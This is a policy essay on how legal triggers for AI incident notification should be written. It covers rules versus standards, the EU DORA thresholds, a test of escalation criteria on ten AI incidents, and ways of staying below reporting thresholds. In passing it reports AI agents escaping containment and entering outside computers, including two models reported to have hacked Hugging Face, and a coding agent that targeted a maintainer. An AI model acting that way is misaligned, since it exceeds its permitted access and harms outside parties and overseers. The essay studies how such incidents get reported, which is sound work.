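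Posner accepts that economic models can draw attention to important factors even when nobody can measure them exactly. His more practical objection is that lawmakers copy earlier laws instead of calculating in this way. New York's legislators, for example, could take most of their list of incidents from California's. Copying can make k very small for the second legislature, whatever it was for the first, but it also carries over any gaps in the original list.

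### Delay and missed events

Kaplow's c includes the price of advice but not the time it takes, which matters in an emergency. Suppose interpreting "serious" takes a day longer than checking a list, and every hour of delay in a real emergency adds $100,000 of damage. The extra day then costs $2.4 million. Adding that to the $600,000 in the top row of the table makes the standard more expensive than the rule, even with only five assessments.

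Interpreting the trigger delays notification much less if the duty-holder may send a short preliminary report before it has finished, as in the European Commission's draft guidance. Counting computers under a rule can also be slow.

The cost of missing an emergency can exceed all the legal costs. If a missed emergency costs $200 million, a one-percentage-point increase in the probability of missing it adds $2 million to the expected cost, as much as the rule costs to write. At those stakes, a drafter should choose whichever form misses fewer emergencies and give little weight to legal costs.

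Kaplow expects people to follow rules more closely than standards because they can more easily find out what a rule requires. Closer compliance helps only if the rule has the right content, since a developer that follows an under-inclusive rule won't report real emergencies that the rule leaves out.

Bodansky describes an opposing argument from military experts, who resist fixed rules about targets in war because circumstances vary widely and a legal mistake can have serious consequences. A ban on bombing chemical factories, for example, would protect even a factory that was vital to the enemy and would pollute very little if hit. On this view, high stakes are a reason to leave commanders with general principles such as necessity and proportionality.

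The argument is weaker for notification. High stakes make both bad judgement and bad rules more harmful, and a developer may have its own reasons to read "serious" narrowly. An overly broad notification rule is also less harmful than an overly broad targeting rule, which could lose a battle. Officials can dismiss unnecessary reports, at least until there are too many to read.

### Events that nobody foresaw

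Kaplow's model assumes that drafters who spend enough can work out how the law should treat an event, but no amount of spending makes this possible for an event nobody has thought of. In the U.S. Supreme Court's 1934 railway-crossing decision, Justice Benjamin Cardozo warned that rules are most likely to go wrong when there is no experience to base them on.

Treaty drafters have faced a milder form of this problem. The United Nations climate convention aims to keep greenhouse gases below a level that would cause "dangerous" interference with the climate. Bodansky explains that a fixed limit, such as 450 or 550 parts per million, would have given governments better guidance, but scientists couldn't say which limit was right and governments would not have agreed on one. The negotiators at least knew what they wanted to measure. People drafting an AI trigger may not know whether the next emergency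 will show up in the number of computers broken into, the money lost, or something that nobody is measuring.

The rarity and variety of emergencies are the best economic reason to keep an open test in a trigger, but a weaker reason to rely on that test alone. Drafters can still write specific rules for the events they can foresee, such as an agent entering outside computers. Developers would then need a lawyer's advice on fewer events.

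### What a regulator can learn from a standard

A standard might also reveal information that a regulator could not get by writing a rule. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) uses bank capital as an example. Higher capital makes the banking system safer. In the paper's model, the regulator knows how much that safety is worth, but only each bank knows what holding more capital would cost it. A regulator that writes a rule has to guess those costs. Under a standard such as "take due care", banks act before they know exactly what the regulator will require, and the regulator can see what they did. If many banks raised their capital without a specific order, doing so was probably cheap, and the regulator can require it of every bank.

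One of their numerical examples shows how starting with a standard can be better than starting with a rule. A precaution is worth 0.5 to society. It costs some firms 0.1 and others 1, and the regulator thinks every possible mix of the two kinds is equally likely. The average cost is 0.55, so the best rule requires nothing and the expected gain is zero. Under a standard, the low-cost firms take the precaution and the high-cost firms don't, so the regulator learns the actual mix before it sets a requirement for all of them. Firms that guessed wrong pay 0.05 to change course, but the expected gain is still 0.076. If the regulator starts out less uncertain about the mix, the gain falls to 0.046 because it has less to learn.

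The result depends on there being many small firms that can change course cheaply. If changing course costs more than a low-cost firm would spend on the precaution, all the firms act alike and the regulator learns nothing. A single large firm knows that its conduct will shape the requirement, so it can do very little at first, and the regulator may not find it worthwhile to insist on later changes if they are expensive. A rule set in advance avoids this problem, though Kotowski and colleagues find that a standard can still work better with a single firm when the cost of changing course is moderate.

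The advantage that Kotowski and colleagues found is probably small for notification by frontier developers. Advanced AI has few large developers, and the US–China channel has two governments. A developer that reports every odd event under a vague trigger shows that it can report easily, which invites the regulator to demand more, so it has a reason to report less. The regulator in Kotowski and colleagues' model also sees what every firm does, whereas the office that receives AI incident reports sees only what developers send. And a company can hire more monitoring staff next year, but it can't send last month's warning in time. The advantage might be larger among the many companies that deploy AI systems, if an auditor could see the incidents they left out.

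### Applications to treaties and AI

Negotiation between states adds to the cost of writing a rule, because every state has to accept every number in it. Bodansky observes that vague principles are easier to agree on, since each government can keep its own interpretation. Countries accepted the climate convention's principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities" although they would not have agreed on a formula for sharing out emissions. Part of the apparent saving on k from using a standard therefore comes from postponing disagreement.

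According to Bodansky, states also prefer rules when they think about binding others and standards when they think about being bound themselves. They need exact terms most when each will act only if the others do, as in arms control. Notification between rivals is probably such a case. Washington has more reason to tell Beijing about the escaped agent if it can count on Beijing to report a Chinese one, but a channel for "serious" incidents gives it little assurance that Beijing will.

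Even if governments do the work of drafting an exact trigger, officials may later treat it as a general test. *Rules and Standards in the Application of International Humanitarian Law* uses law and economics to argue that the law of war has recently moved in this direction, from rules towards standards.

*Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* (2023) uses Kaplow's argument to support rules. It argues that rules make sense as AI spreads through ordinary life, because writing a law is worth the effort when people apply it frequently. The argument concerns everyday requirements such as robustness, so it doesn't transfer directly to emergencies. But wider use of AI would produce more near-threshold events even if emergencies stayed rare.

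Standards work best for uncommon conduct that officials can judge case by case. A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *can we rely on law*, suggests that AI could let many people devise plausible workarounds at once, each of which would take weeks to judge. The post doesn't estimate how many workarounds there would be. It recommends broad definitions and tribunals that can handle far more cases, rather than giving up standards.

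*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting with high-level principles for advanced AI and making most requirements more specific over time, though some could be rules from the start. This recommendation is about safety practices in general. It assumes that the risks are poorly understood and changing quickly, that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules, and that developers can cope with uncertainty about what the law requires. The paper says that people who reject these assumptions might prefer more rules.

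Their reasoning fits a safety plan better than an emergency. A developer that can work with a vague requirement over a year may struggle to interpret one over a weekend, and a regulator can judge only the incidents it knows about. Schuett and colleagues want regulators and third parties to watch closely how companies apply the principles. For a notification duty, they would also have to review the incidents that companies decided not to report. In the worked example with 200 assessments, 199 events were not emergencies, and the companies' reasons for not reporting them would be among the best evidence for anyone who later wanted to write a rule.

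## Whether numerical harm thresholds can be checked, and what they miss

The economic case for rules assumes that the facts are fairly easy to establish. With a speed limit they are, because a police officer can measure a car's speed as it passes. But the numerical thresholds in AI notification duties are mostly amounts of harm, such as 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. A developer can check whether such a threshold has been met only if the law defines the quantity clearly and the developer gets the data before the deadline.

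A threshold that nobody could apply on the day of the event can still be useful in an inspection months later, when the regulator has more time, but by then it is too late for a warning.

### Deaths, money, users and hours

Death is well defined, but a trigger counts only deaths that an AI system caused. If an agent shuts down a hospital's ventilators, the hospital knows within minutes that patients are dying and probably learns why within days. If someone dies by suicide after months of talking to a chatbot, a coroner may need a year to reach a finding, and the finding may not mention the chatbot. The coroner may never see the conversations, and the developer, which has them, may never hear of the death.

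Financial losses usually take longer to establish, and the law first has to define which losses count. Under SB 53, a fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill. If a cyberattack cuts a company's market value by $2 billion and causes $30 million of damage to its systems, only the $30 million counts towards the $1 billion threshold. To establish that figure, the developer would have to ask the victim for its invoices.

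It can also be unclear which system caused a loss. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) describes pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market that reacted to one another until prices rose, without explicit coordination. Drivers paid more, but any division of their losses among the algorithms would be close to arbitrary.

The number of users affected is available sooner, because the company running a service usually knows who logs in. But it can be difficult to decide who was "affected". For example, an intruder may have been able to read a million people's records but copied only 2,000. Also, the company that can count the users is often not the one that developed the model.

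Hours of disruption are the easiest of these quantities to check. Monitoring software records when a service stops, and the operator can track the total during the outage. But a threshold based on hours of disruption misses an agent that quietly copies a database, because the copying doesn't disrupt any service.

### The DORA thresholds in European finance

Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to report major incidents in their computer systems. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) contains the thresholds, which cover far more kinds of harm than California's two figures. An incident is normally major if it affects a critical service and meets at least two of these six thresholds:

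| Criterion | What meets the threshold |
|---|---|
| Clients and transactions | More than 10% of the service's clients, or more than 100,000 clients; more than 30% of financial counterparts; more than 10% of average daily transactions, by number or value; or any client or counterpart of particular importance |
| Duration and downtime | An incident longer than 24 hours, or more than two hours' downtime in a service that supports critical functions |
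| Geographical spread | An impact in at least two member states |
| Economic impact | Costs and losses that exceed €100,000 or are likely to |
| Reputation | Media coverage, repeated complaints, a likely failure to meet regulatory requirements, or a likely loss of clients that matters to the business |
| Data losses | An adverse effect on the firm's business objectives or on its ability to meet regulatory requirements |

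Suppose a bank's payment service goes down for three hours, affecting 20,000 of its 500,000 clients and costing €60,000. The incident meets the downtime threshold but not the client or cost thresholds, so the bank doesn't have to report it if it stays out of the news and within one country. If some of the affected clients live in a second member state, it becomes a major incident.

The rule is different for break-ins. If someone maliciously gains unauthorised access to a firm's systems and data losses may result, the incident is major even if it meets no second threshold. The Commission explained in the preamble that intrusions may not meet many of the criteria, even though they can have serious consequences before anyone knows their impact. So the drafters chose not to rely on their numerical thresholds for the kind of event that most resembles an escaped agent. If one of the three organisations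 in the escaped-agent case were a European bank, it might have to report the intrusion before it knew what it had lost, but it would first have to decide whether access can be "malicious" when no human intended it.

The EU's three financial supervisory agencies published results from the first year in their *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026). According to the report, a firm must send an initial notification within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. A fuller report is due within 72 hours of that notification, and a final report within a month after that.

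Firms therefore have to classify an incident using what they know on the first day. If a firm can't count the affected clients, the regulation requires an estimate based on comparable periods, so a bank whose app failed on a Sunday might use figures from earlier Sundays. Firms also estimate costs they can't yet determine and how long ongoing incidents will last.

Firms reported 3,383 major incidents for 2025, not counting the roughly 15% that still had no final report by early February 2026. Most qualified as major because of downtime or duration, or because of the clients and transactions affected. The cost data were poor. Firms reported zero costs in almost 40% of cases and less than €1,000 in around 10%, and they left the field blank in another 15%. The ESAs suspect that some of the zeros are mistakes, because staff time spent on an incident counts as a cost. Some firms entered dates in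 the field for money recovered. All these figures come from final reports, when costs should be much easier to establish than on the first day.

Banks have made the same complaint. AFME's *DORA Incident Reporting* (2025), a position paper from a trade body for banks, describes the €100,000 test as difficult to apply in real time. In *DORA Incident Reporting* (2026), AFME added that its members had resorted to subjective estimates, and it asked the EU to stop using cost to classify incidents. A trade body has an interest in fewer reports, but the regulators' data support AFME on this point.

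The thresholds also seem to catch many small incidents. Almost 60% of the major incidents affected fewer than 1,000 clients, or none. The ESAs suggest firms may have contained these incidents quickly. AFME argues instead that the thresholds are only loosely related to actual impact. It says its members' incidents routinely met the two-member-state test, often with little or no effect on clients. Some of the small numbers may also come from small firms, where a few hundred people can be more than 10% of the clients.

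The published totals can't separate these explanations, but AFME's seems at least partly right. Three hours of downtime with some effect on branches in two countries is enough to make an incident major, even if no client notices. Downtime is a poor measure of harm, although it is easy to check and triggers many reports.

Even the number of incidents depends on how people count them. Each firm that an event affects files its own report, so the failure of the euro area's main payment system in February 2025 and the power cut in Spain and Portugal that April each produced a spike in the monthly figures. A legislature that relied on the annual total would overestimate how often emergencies occur.

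### A test on ten AI incidents

There is much less evidence on AI triggers. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, wrote a set of criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response, then applied it to ten incidents. They started with 27 possible criteria from AI law, incident databases and fields such as public health and finance, and reduced them to eight:

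1. Whether AI helped cause the incident.
2. Whether an existing exclusion applies, such as one for military use.
3. Whether a model helped with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, someone stole a model's weights, or the developer lost control. Any of these leads to immediate escalation, even without confirmed harm.
4. Whether the incident shares a root cause with earlier ones, in which case assessors consider them together.
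5. What kind of harm occurred, and whether it reached level 4 ("severe") on a five-level scale.
6. Whether containing the incident requires international coordination.
7. Whether permanent damage in one country has effects in others.
8. Whether the incident was a near miss that revealed a weakness in other systems or countries.

There are three possible outcomes. "Escalate" means that countries need to coordinate a response, "alert" means that they should share information or offer help, and "discard" means that no international response is necessary. An "alert" here is therefore much more modest than a declaration to the world.

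For each incident, the researchers asked which criterion would have triggered a response and what evidence was available at the time. They then varied details, such as the number of countries involved, to see when the outcome would change.

| Incident | Outcome |
|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers use Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage against critical infrastructure | Escalate |
| Users of the chatbot Grok create sexualised images of people without their consent | Escalate |
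| Security researchers get into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert |
| Chatbot users suffer psychological harm | Escalate |
| A coding agent publicly targets a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert |
| Indian authorities stop an alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard |
| The Israeli military reportedly uses AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly fails to warn authorities about a user who later carries out a school shooting | Discard |
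| Russian military intelligence funds a campaign of AI-generated fake news | Escalate |
| Pro-Russian websites plant disinformation in AI training data | Escalate |

The criteria worked best on sudden, severe incidents in which AI played a clear part, such as the espionage campaign. The reasons for discarding cases had little to do with severity. Nobody had confirmed that AI contributed to the ricin plot, the targeting systems were military, and AI might have helped detect the school shooting but did not cause it.

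The Grok images and the psychological harm scored level 3 in several categories but did not reach level 4 in any, so under the stated criteria both should have fallen below the severity threshold. The paper nevertheless records both as escalated, on the grounds that the grouped incidents were severe enough, and doesn't explain the inconsistency.

The test is more useful for showing where criteria fail than for measuring how often they fail. It covers only ten incidents, which the researchers chose to represent different kinds of risk. They applied their own criteria, without independent assessors, and acknowledge that others might have judged the cases differently. The five escalations out of ten can't be treated as a detection rate because there was no agreed set of right answers to compare the results with.

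### Four ways to miss an incident

Gomez and colleagues used the exercise to identify design patterns in the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 that lead to missed events. One is waiting for confirmed harm. A developer may know that someone has stolen a model's weights but be unable to see what the thief does with them. The researchers describe SB 53's item on stolen weights as covering property damage, but the item covers only death and bodily injury, so the gap is wider than they suggest.

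No casualty or loss threshold can be met until somebody gets hurt or loses money. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. If AI incidents follow a similar pattern, a threshold for serious harm would miss nearly all the events that could have served as a warning.

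Another pattern is judging each incident separately. At the peak, Grok users were producing about 6,700 of the images an hour. Gomez and colleagues thought that one image might score 2 or 3 for severity, while millions of them together would score 4 or 5. (This is hard to square with their finding that the case never reached level 4 in any one category.)

A drafter can reduce the number of missed events by adding an aggregation clause, which counts related events together, but someone then has to decide which events are related. Under DORA, incidents that recur within six months and have the same apparent root cause count as one major incident if together they meet the test. Most firms have to check for such incidents every month. AFME wants the EU to abolish the clause because of its cost and complexity, and says it catches very minor incidents.

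Some tests fail because nobody can apply them in practice. The EU AI Act requires developers to report infringements of obligations that protect fundamental rights. To do that, a developer would need a list of those obligations and a way for its engineers to detect an infringement in the data. Gomez and colleagues also criticise California's figures, but for leaving out too much, since a breach that harms 10,000 users could fall below both. They prefer the DORA thresholds and quote the figures correctly, but they don't mention that an incident normally has to meet two thresholds and affect a critical service.

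The last pattern is treating a continuing condition as a single event. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. This did not begin on any particular day. A trigger of 100,000 affected users would require a report every week, and the recipient would soon learn nothing new from the reports. A trigger that required a distinct incident might never lead to a report.

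Two of these patterns can arise without numerical thresholds. Tests that nobody can apply result mainly from open wording, and a duty to report "serious incidents" could fail to cover a continuing condition just as easily as a duty with a threshold of 50 casualties.

### Who has the evidence

Gomez and colleagues use the term "detection asymmetry" for a problem that affects every kind of trigger. For most types of AI incident, the developer holds almost all the early evidence and has the least incentive to report it. They see this as an argument for compulsory reporting. There may be a very large amount of evidence. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI and Anthropic were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents.

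A numerical trigger doesn't remove the developer's information advantage over the regulator. If the law required a report whenever an agent entered more than 100 computers, a regulator would still have to accept the developer's count unless it could inspect the logs. With the logs, the regulator could recount the computers, whereas under a standard such as "serious" it would also have to argue about what the word means. Numbers therefore make it easier to check a report or a refusal to report, but they don't help a regulator that has never heard of the incident.

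Developers don't hold all the evidence, however. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* (Gomez and Machado, 2026) describes state-run influence campaigns that left no trace in any developer's systems. Intelligence agencies and journalists discovered them.

Aviation has an advantage here because several groups can report the same event. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that American aviation authorities receive reports of 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most reports come through one central system, but air traffic staff supplied 7% and added details to another 7%. An AI regulator could check on developers in a similar way by also taking reports from the owners of computers that an agent had entered.

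In the escaped-agent case, those owners would have the crucial information. The incident almost certainly falls below California's casualty and loss thresholds. It might meet a $1 million loss threshold, but the developer couldn't check that on Monday without asking the three organisations what they had lost, and asking would have told them about the intrusion.

Something similar happened in July 2026, when two OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and hacked Hugging Face. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, reported that it was still unclear whether customer or partner data had been taken. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the incident did not trigger California's law, and OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily. LawAI, a legal research institute, considers it "far from clear" whether the incident was reportable under the state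 laws, and notes that three of the laws' four categories require actual harm.

California may not have meant to cover such cases. Its Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Drafters can deliberately set a high threshold to receive fewer reports, but some serious intrusions will then go unreported.

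### Monitoring changes in a rate

Gomez and colleagues propose a different kind of numerical threshold for continuing harms. In their "tolerance-based monitoring", a developer tracks how often a harm occurs and reports abnormal changes in its rate, severity or distribution. Financial firms already do this with fraud, which never stops entirely. They compare their losses with a baseline and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance.

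For ChatGPT, the law might require a report if the share of users with these signs stayed a fifth above its baseline for four weeks. With a baseline of 0.07%, the trigger would be 0.084%, or about 100,000 more people if the total number of users stayed the same. This is still a rule, but it can cover a worsening problem that has no clear beginning.

However, the developer would not have to report the original 500,000 people, because they are the baseline. It would also not have to report if the number of users doubled and the share stayed at 0.07%, even though a million people would then show the signs. A drafter concerned about total harm would need a second threshold for the number of people, or a requirement to publish the baseline regularly.

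Baselines also need a lot of data. Suppose developers together record an average of four agent escapes per quarter, and the escapes are independent. Even if the underlying risk never changed, chance would produce eight or more in about one quarter in 20, so a doubling would be weak evidence that the risk had risen. If the average were 400 per quarter, chance would produce a 20% increase in fewer than one quarter in 10,000. Tolerance-based monitoring therefore suits common harms much better than rare emergencies, and it would probably miss a single escaped agent.

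Gomez and colleagues accept that too few AI incidents have been recorded to set reliable baselines, and that developers hold most of the data on everyday use. They want developers to agree on categories of harm and monitor them continuously before anyone sets tolerances. At present the published figures are occasional snapshots, and nobody can combine them into one baseline because companies measure different things. OpenAI counted users with possible signs of psychosis or mania, while Anthropic looked for conversations that might leave a user less able to think or act independently. Anthropic found severe cases in fewer than one in 1,000 interactions, and they became more common between late 2024 and late 2025.

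Without common definitions, each developer would in effect choose its own baseline, and some changes in recorded harm would come from changes in how it was measured. A company that improved its detection software would record more cases even if its users were no worse off. If that increase alone triggered a report, the company would have a reason to look less closely for cases.

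## Structuring and other ways of staying below a reporting threshold

People who know a reporting threshold can change what they do to stay below it. One way is structuring, which means arranging or dividing conduct so that each part stays below the threshold. American banks have to report cash transactions of more than $10,000, so a customer with $18,000 in cash might deposit it in two amounts of $9,000.

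Structuring differs from plain concealment. A customer who gives the bank a false name is hiding a fact, but someone who makes two $9,000 deposits can use their own name, and every entry in the bank's records will be true.

Lawful avoidance is harder to tell apart from structuring, because it can have the same aim and method. In 1862 Congress put a two-cent tax on cheques for $20 or more. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court recalled its own 1873 statement that someone who owed $20 could legally pay with two $10 cheques and save the tax. The Court also mentioned taxpayers who give somebody $10,000 on 31 December and another $10,000 the next day, so that they don't have to report either gift. The main difference is that a law forbids dividing a cash deposit, while no law forbade dividing the cheque or the gift.

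Some people stay below a threshold because they have changed their conduct as the drafters hoped. Suppose developers must report any agent that enters more than 100 outside computers. A developer that strengthens its test network, so that an escaping agent reaches 20 computers instead of 200, has nothing to report and has made other people safer. But an official who sees only that reports have fallen can't distinguish that developer from one that records a single escape into 200 computers as four incidents of 50.

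### The $10,000 rule

Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act in 1970 because criminals were using banks more. Under Treasury regulations, the bank files the report, and customers don't have to file anything. The $10,000 reporting threshold has not changed in over fifty years, and banks filed about 21.5 million reports in 2025, according to the House Financial Services Committee (2026). Lawmakers from both parties have pressed the Treasury to raise the threshold (Roland, 2026, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*).

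Drug traffickers responded to the rule by dividing their cash. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Structuring*, a guide for prosecutors, explains that courts in several parts of the country did not consider this a crime, which made money-laundering schemes harder to prosecute. Congress outlawed the practice in 1986. The statute, *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, applies to anyone who acts "for the purpose of evading" the reporting requirement. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases.

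The offence of structuring is limited almost entirely by purpose. FFIEC's *Appendix G*, guidance from American bank regulators, quotes a definition that covers one or more transactions, of any amount, at one or more banks, on one or more days, "in any manner". A single deposit of $9,500 could qualify if it was made to avoid a report. But the guidance says bank staff should look at a customer's account history and business before concluding that deposits of $9,900 on Monday and $9,900 on Wednesday are structuring. The $10,000 threshold is a very clear rule, but the law against evading it depends on the customer's intent.

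### Proving intent

In October 1988 Waldemar Ratzlaf ran up a $160,000 debt playing blackjack at a casino in Reno, Nevada. A week later he returned with $100,000 in cash. Casino staff told him that they would have to report a cash payment of more than $10,000 but could accept a cashier's cheque, and they lent him a limousine and an employee so he could visit nearby banks. The banks had to report large cash transactions too, so Ratzlaf bought cheques for $9,500 each from different banks and paid off $76,000 of the debt.

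Ratzlaf admitted dividing the cash to avoid the reports. A jury convicted him, but the Supreme Court reversed the conviction five to four. The penalty clause covered people "willfully violating" the law, and the majority held that prosecutors therefore had to prove Ratzlaf knew that structuring was illegal. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that structuring is "not inevitably nefarious". A shopkeeper might take $9,500 to the bank twice a week because she fears a tax audit, and other people may worry about burglars or want to hide their wealth from a former spouse. Justice Harry Blackmun dissented. He thought it was enough that anyone guilty of structuring already had to know about the bank's reporting duty and intend to defeat it.

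The Department of Justice had to drop many pending cases because its agents had usually not collected evidence of what defendants knew about the law. People already convicted began to challenge their convictions. Eight months after the decision, Congress removed the requirement to prove willfulness in structuring prosecutions. Prosecutors now have to prove that a defendant knew about the bank's reporting duty and meant to evade it, but not that the defendant knew structuring was a crime.

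The easier test also led to seizures from people with no apparent link to other crimes. TIGTA's *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), an audit by the Treasury's tax inspectorate, reviewed a random sample of cases from 2012 to 2014 in which the tax authority had seized money mainly for structuring. The auditors could determine where the money came from in 278 cases, and in 252 of them (91%) they found no sign of an illegal source or of any crime besides the structuring. Most of these cases involved ordinary cash-heavy businesses. Investigators had inferred intent mainly from the pattern of deposits and usually interviewed the owners only after taking the money. In 54 cases the owners gave realistic explanations, but in 43 of those the auditors found no evidence that anyone had considered the explanations.

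The 91% suggests that investigators who look for deposits just under $10,000 will find many people the law was not mainly meant for. It is not an error rate, since a restaurant owner can illegally structure honest takings. The tax authority stopped most such seizures in 2014. A 2019 law, quoted in Reason's *New Law Stops IRS From Stealing People's Money*, now allows them only if the money came from an illegal source or the owner was hiding some other crime.

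The question in *Ratzlaf* would probably matter less for AI. Blackmun pointed out that it arose because the customer divides the cash but the bank has to file the report. Under an AI notification duty, the developer would both count the incidents and file the report, so a developer that knew it had to report and deliberately didn't would also know that it was breaking the law. Prosecutors would have more trouble with a developer that claimed it had honestly counted four incidents instead of one.

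### Measuring evasion from a pattern

Researchers can often detect evasion without knowing anyone's motives. If a threshold doesn't affect behavior, the number of cases should change smoothly across it. When people avoid the threshold, there will be more cases than expected just below it and fewer just above.

A hypothetical rule requires companies to notify the government of any merger worth more than $100 million. Researchers estimate how many deals to expect in each price band by fitting a smooth curve to the numbers in bands far from the threshold, then compare the estimates with the actual numbers.

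| Value of the deal | Expected | Actual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80–90 million | 55 | 55 | 0 |
| $90–100 million | 50 | 70 | +20 |
| $100–110 million | 45 | 25 | −20 |
| $110–120 million | 40 | 40 | 0 |

Seventy deals fall just below the threshold, 40% more than expected. About 20 of them (29%) seem to have been priced to stay below it, and 20 of the 45 deals expected just above it (44%) are missing. The table can't show which 20 deals were priced this way, so it would not be enough evidence to convict anybody.

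*Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (Kepler, Naiker and Stewart, 2023) found about 40% more American mergers than expected just below the values at which companies must notify competition authorities. These deals tended to have contract terms that gave the parties more room to assign a low value. After the deals, product prices and profit margins rose at both the buyers and their competitors. The contract terms and later price rises make it unlikely that harmless haggling over price explains the whole excess.

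Thresholds also affect conduct when nobody adjusts a price. *Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann, 2019) found that after the United States abruptly raised its merger threshold in 2001, investigations of the newly exempt deals fell to almost zero and mergers between competitors rose sharply among them. Nearly all of the rise was a response to the weaker scrutiny. The companies were not structuring, because they had no duty left to evade, but their response shows that they cared about notification itself. They did so even though the authorities investigate only a minority of the deals they are notified of, about 8.4% for deals up to $50 million above the threshold according to *Stealth Mergers and Investment Outcomes*.

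*What do we really know* (Bennear, 2008) studies factories that stop reporting pollution. American factories must report their releases of a toxic chemical only if they handle enough of it. EPA's *Corporate Environmental Behavior and the Effectiveness of Government Interventions* (2004), which includes an early version of the study, gives the thresholds as 25,000 pounds a year for a chemical that a factory makes or processes and 10,000 pounds for other uses. A factory that cuts such other use from 10,500 pounds to 9,900 can therefore stop reporting even if it releases as much as before. Its releases then disappear from the national data, as though it had cleaned up.

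Factories in Massachusetts report how much of a chemical they use as well as how much they release, and those that stop reporting can say why. Bennear used these answers to find factories that had fallen below the threshold but still used the chemical, and estimated that their missing releases made up at most 40% of the apparent fall in the state's toxic releases. When she ranked factories from cleanest to dirtiest and split them into quarters, up to 45% could have been put in the wrong quarter.

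These are upper limits, and they don't show how many factories were trying to avoid having to report. Some may have found a process that used less of the chemical. Either way, anyone using the data to judge whether pollution had fallen would be misled.

Neither method would work well for AI incidents at present. Comparing cases around a threshold requires records from both sides, and developers don't have to report incidents below it. Officials might notice surprisingly few reports just above 100 computers, but they couldn't see a cluster at 90. Small numbers are also a problem, as they are for baselines. If officials expected five incidents and saw seven, that would be a 40% excess, but chance alone would produce at least seven about one time in four.

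### Chips designed to the export limits

The best-documented case in the AI industry involves export controls on chips. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips that can train advanced AI, but only those that reached both a performance limit and a limit on interconnect speed, the rate at which chips exchange data with each other. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Nvidia and other designers legally developed chips that avoided the restriction. Nvidia did this by keeping the interconnect speed of its versions for China below the limit. Officials believed that such chips could still provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

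Nvidia had changed the feature of its product that the rule measured, without dividing or hiding anything, but the capability that worried the government stayed nearly the same.

Customers could also have divided their purchases. Hughes Hubbard's *U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security Rule*, a law firm's summary, quotes an official concern about buyers "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips" that together matched a restricted one. If the performance limit were 100, four chips rated 30 each would all pass despite totaling 120.

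A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped interconnect speed as a criterion and restricted any chip that exceeded either the old performance limit or a new limit on "performance density", roughly a chip's performance divided by its area. In the invented example, a chip rated 30 has the same density as a chip rated 120 that is four times its size, so a density limit that stops the large chip also stops the small one. Officials said the new limit would cover the A800 and H800, the chips Nvidia had made to comply with the 2022 rule, according to Export Compliance Daily.

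CSET reports that the new limits brought some high-performing gaming chips under control. The limits also introduced the question of whether a chip is "designed or marketed" for data centres, which nobody can settle by measurement. A chip sold to gamers may work well in a data centre.

Exporters of certain chips just below the limits must notify the government, which has 25 days to decide whether they need a licence. A legal summary on Mondaq describes a "gray zone" of chips that stay under the density limit but "contravene the original intention of the rule" and may face government restrictions later. Although designers can calculate a chip's density exactly, they can only guess at what officials intended.

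### What a developer could divide

A gambler or a chip designer can plan around a threshold in advance, but AI developers usually can't, because they don't choose when an agent escapes or how many computers it enters. They do choose how to describe the escape afterwards, so structuring under an AI trigger would mostly mean classifying an incident so that it doesn't require notification.

The most obvious way to stay below a threshold is to split one incident into several. California's definition of a catastrophic risk requires the harm to come from "a single incident", and an escape can be one incident or several depending on whether staff count by agent, by victim or by day. Under a trigger of 30 computers per incident, the escaped agent's 40 computers would qualify if staff counted them as one incident, but not if they counted each of the three organisations separately and none had more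 than 30.

Losses can be divided among companies without anyone planning it. If a trigger required a $1 million loss at one company, a hospital group with three subsidiaries could lose $600,000 at each, or $1.8 million in total, without meeting the trigger. FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses* (2012), guidance from the Treasury's financial crimes office, addresses the same problem in banks' cash reporting when a customer owns several businesses. Banks initially presume that separately incorporated businesses are separate persons, but they have to combine the deposits of businesses that don't operate independently.

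A developer could also delay the count. If staff have found 90 affected computers and nobody reads the remaining logs, the company never learns that there were 110. This is easier under California's deadline than under New York's "reasonable belief" test.

No published case shows an AI developer dividing an incident or delaying a count to avoid a report. This is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because California's duty began only in January 2026 and neither state will publish individual reports. OpenAI's voluntary disclosure of the Hugging Face intrusion is some evidence against such avoidance, though Hugging Face might have discovered the intrusion anyway.

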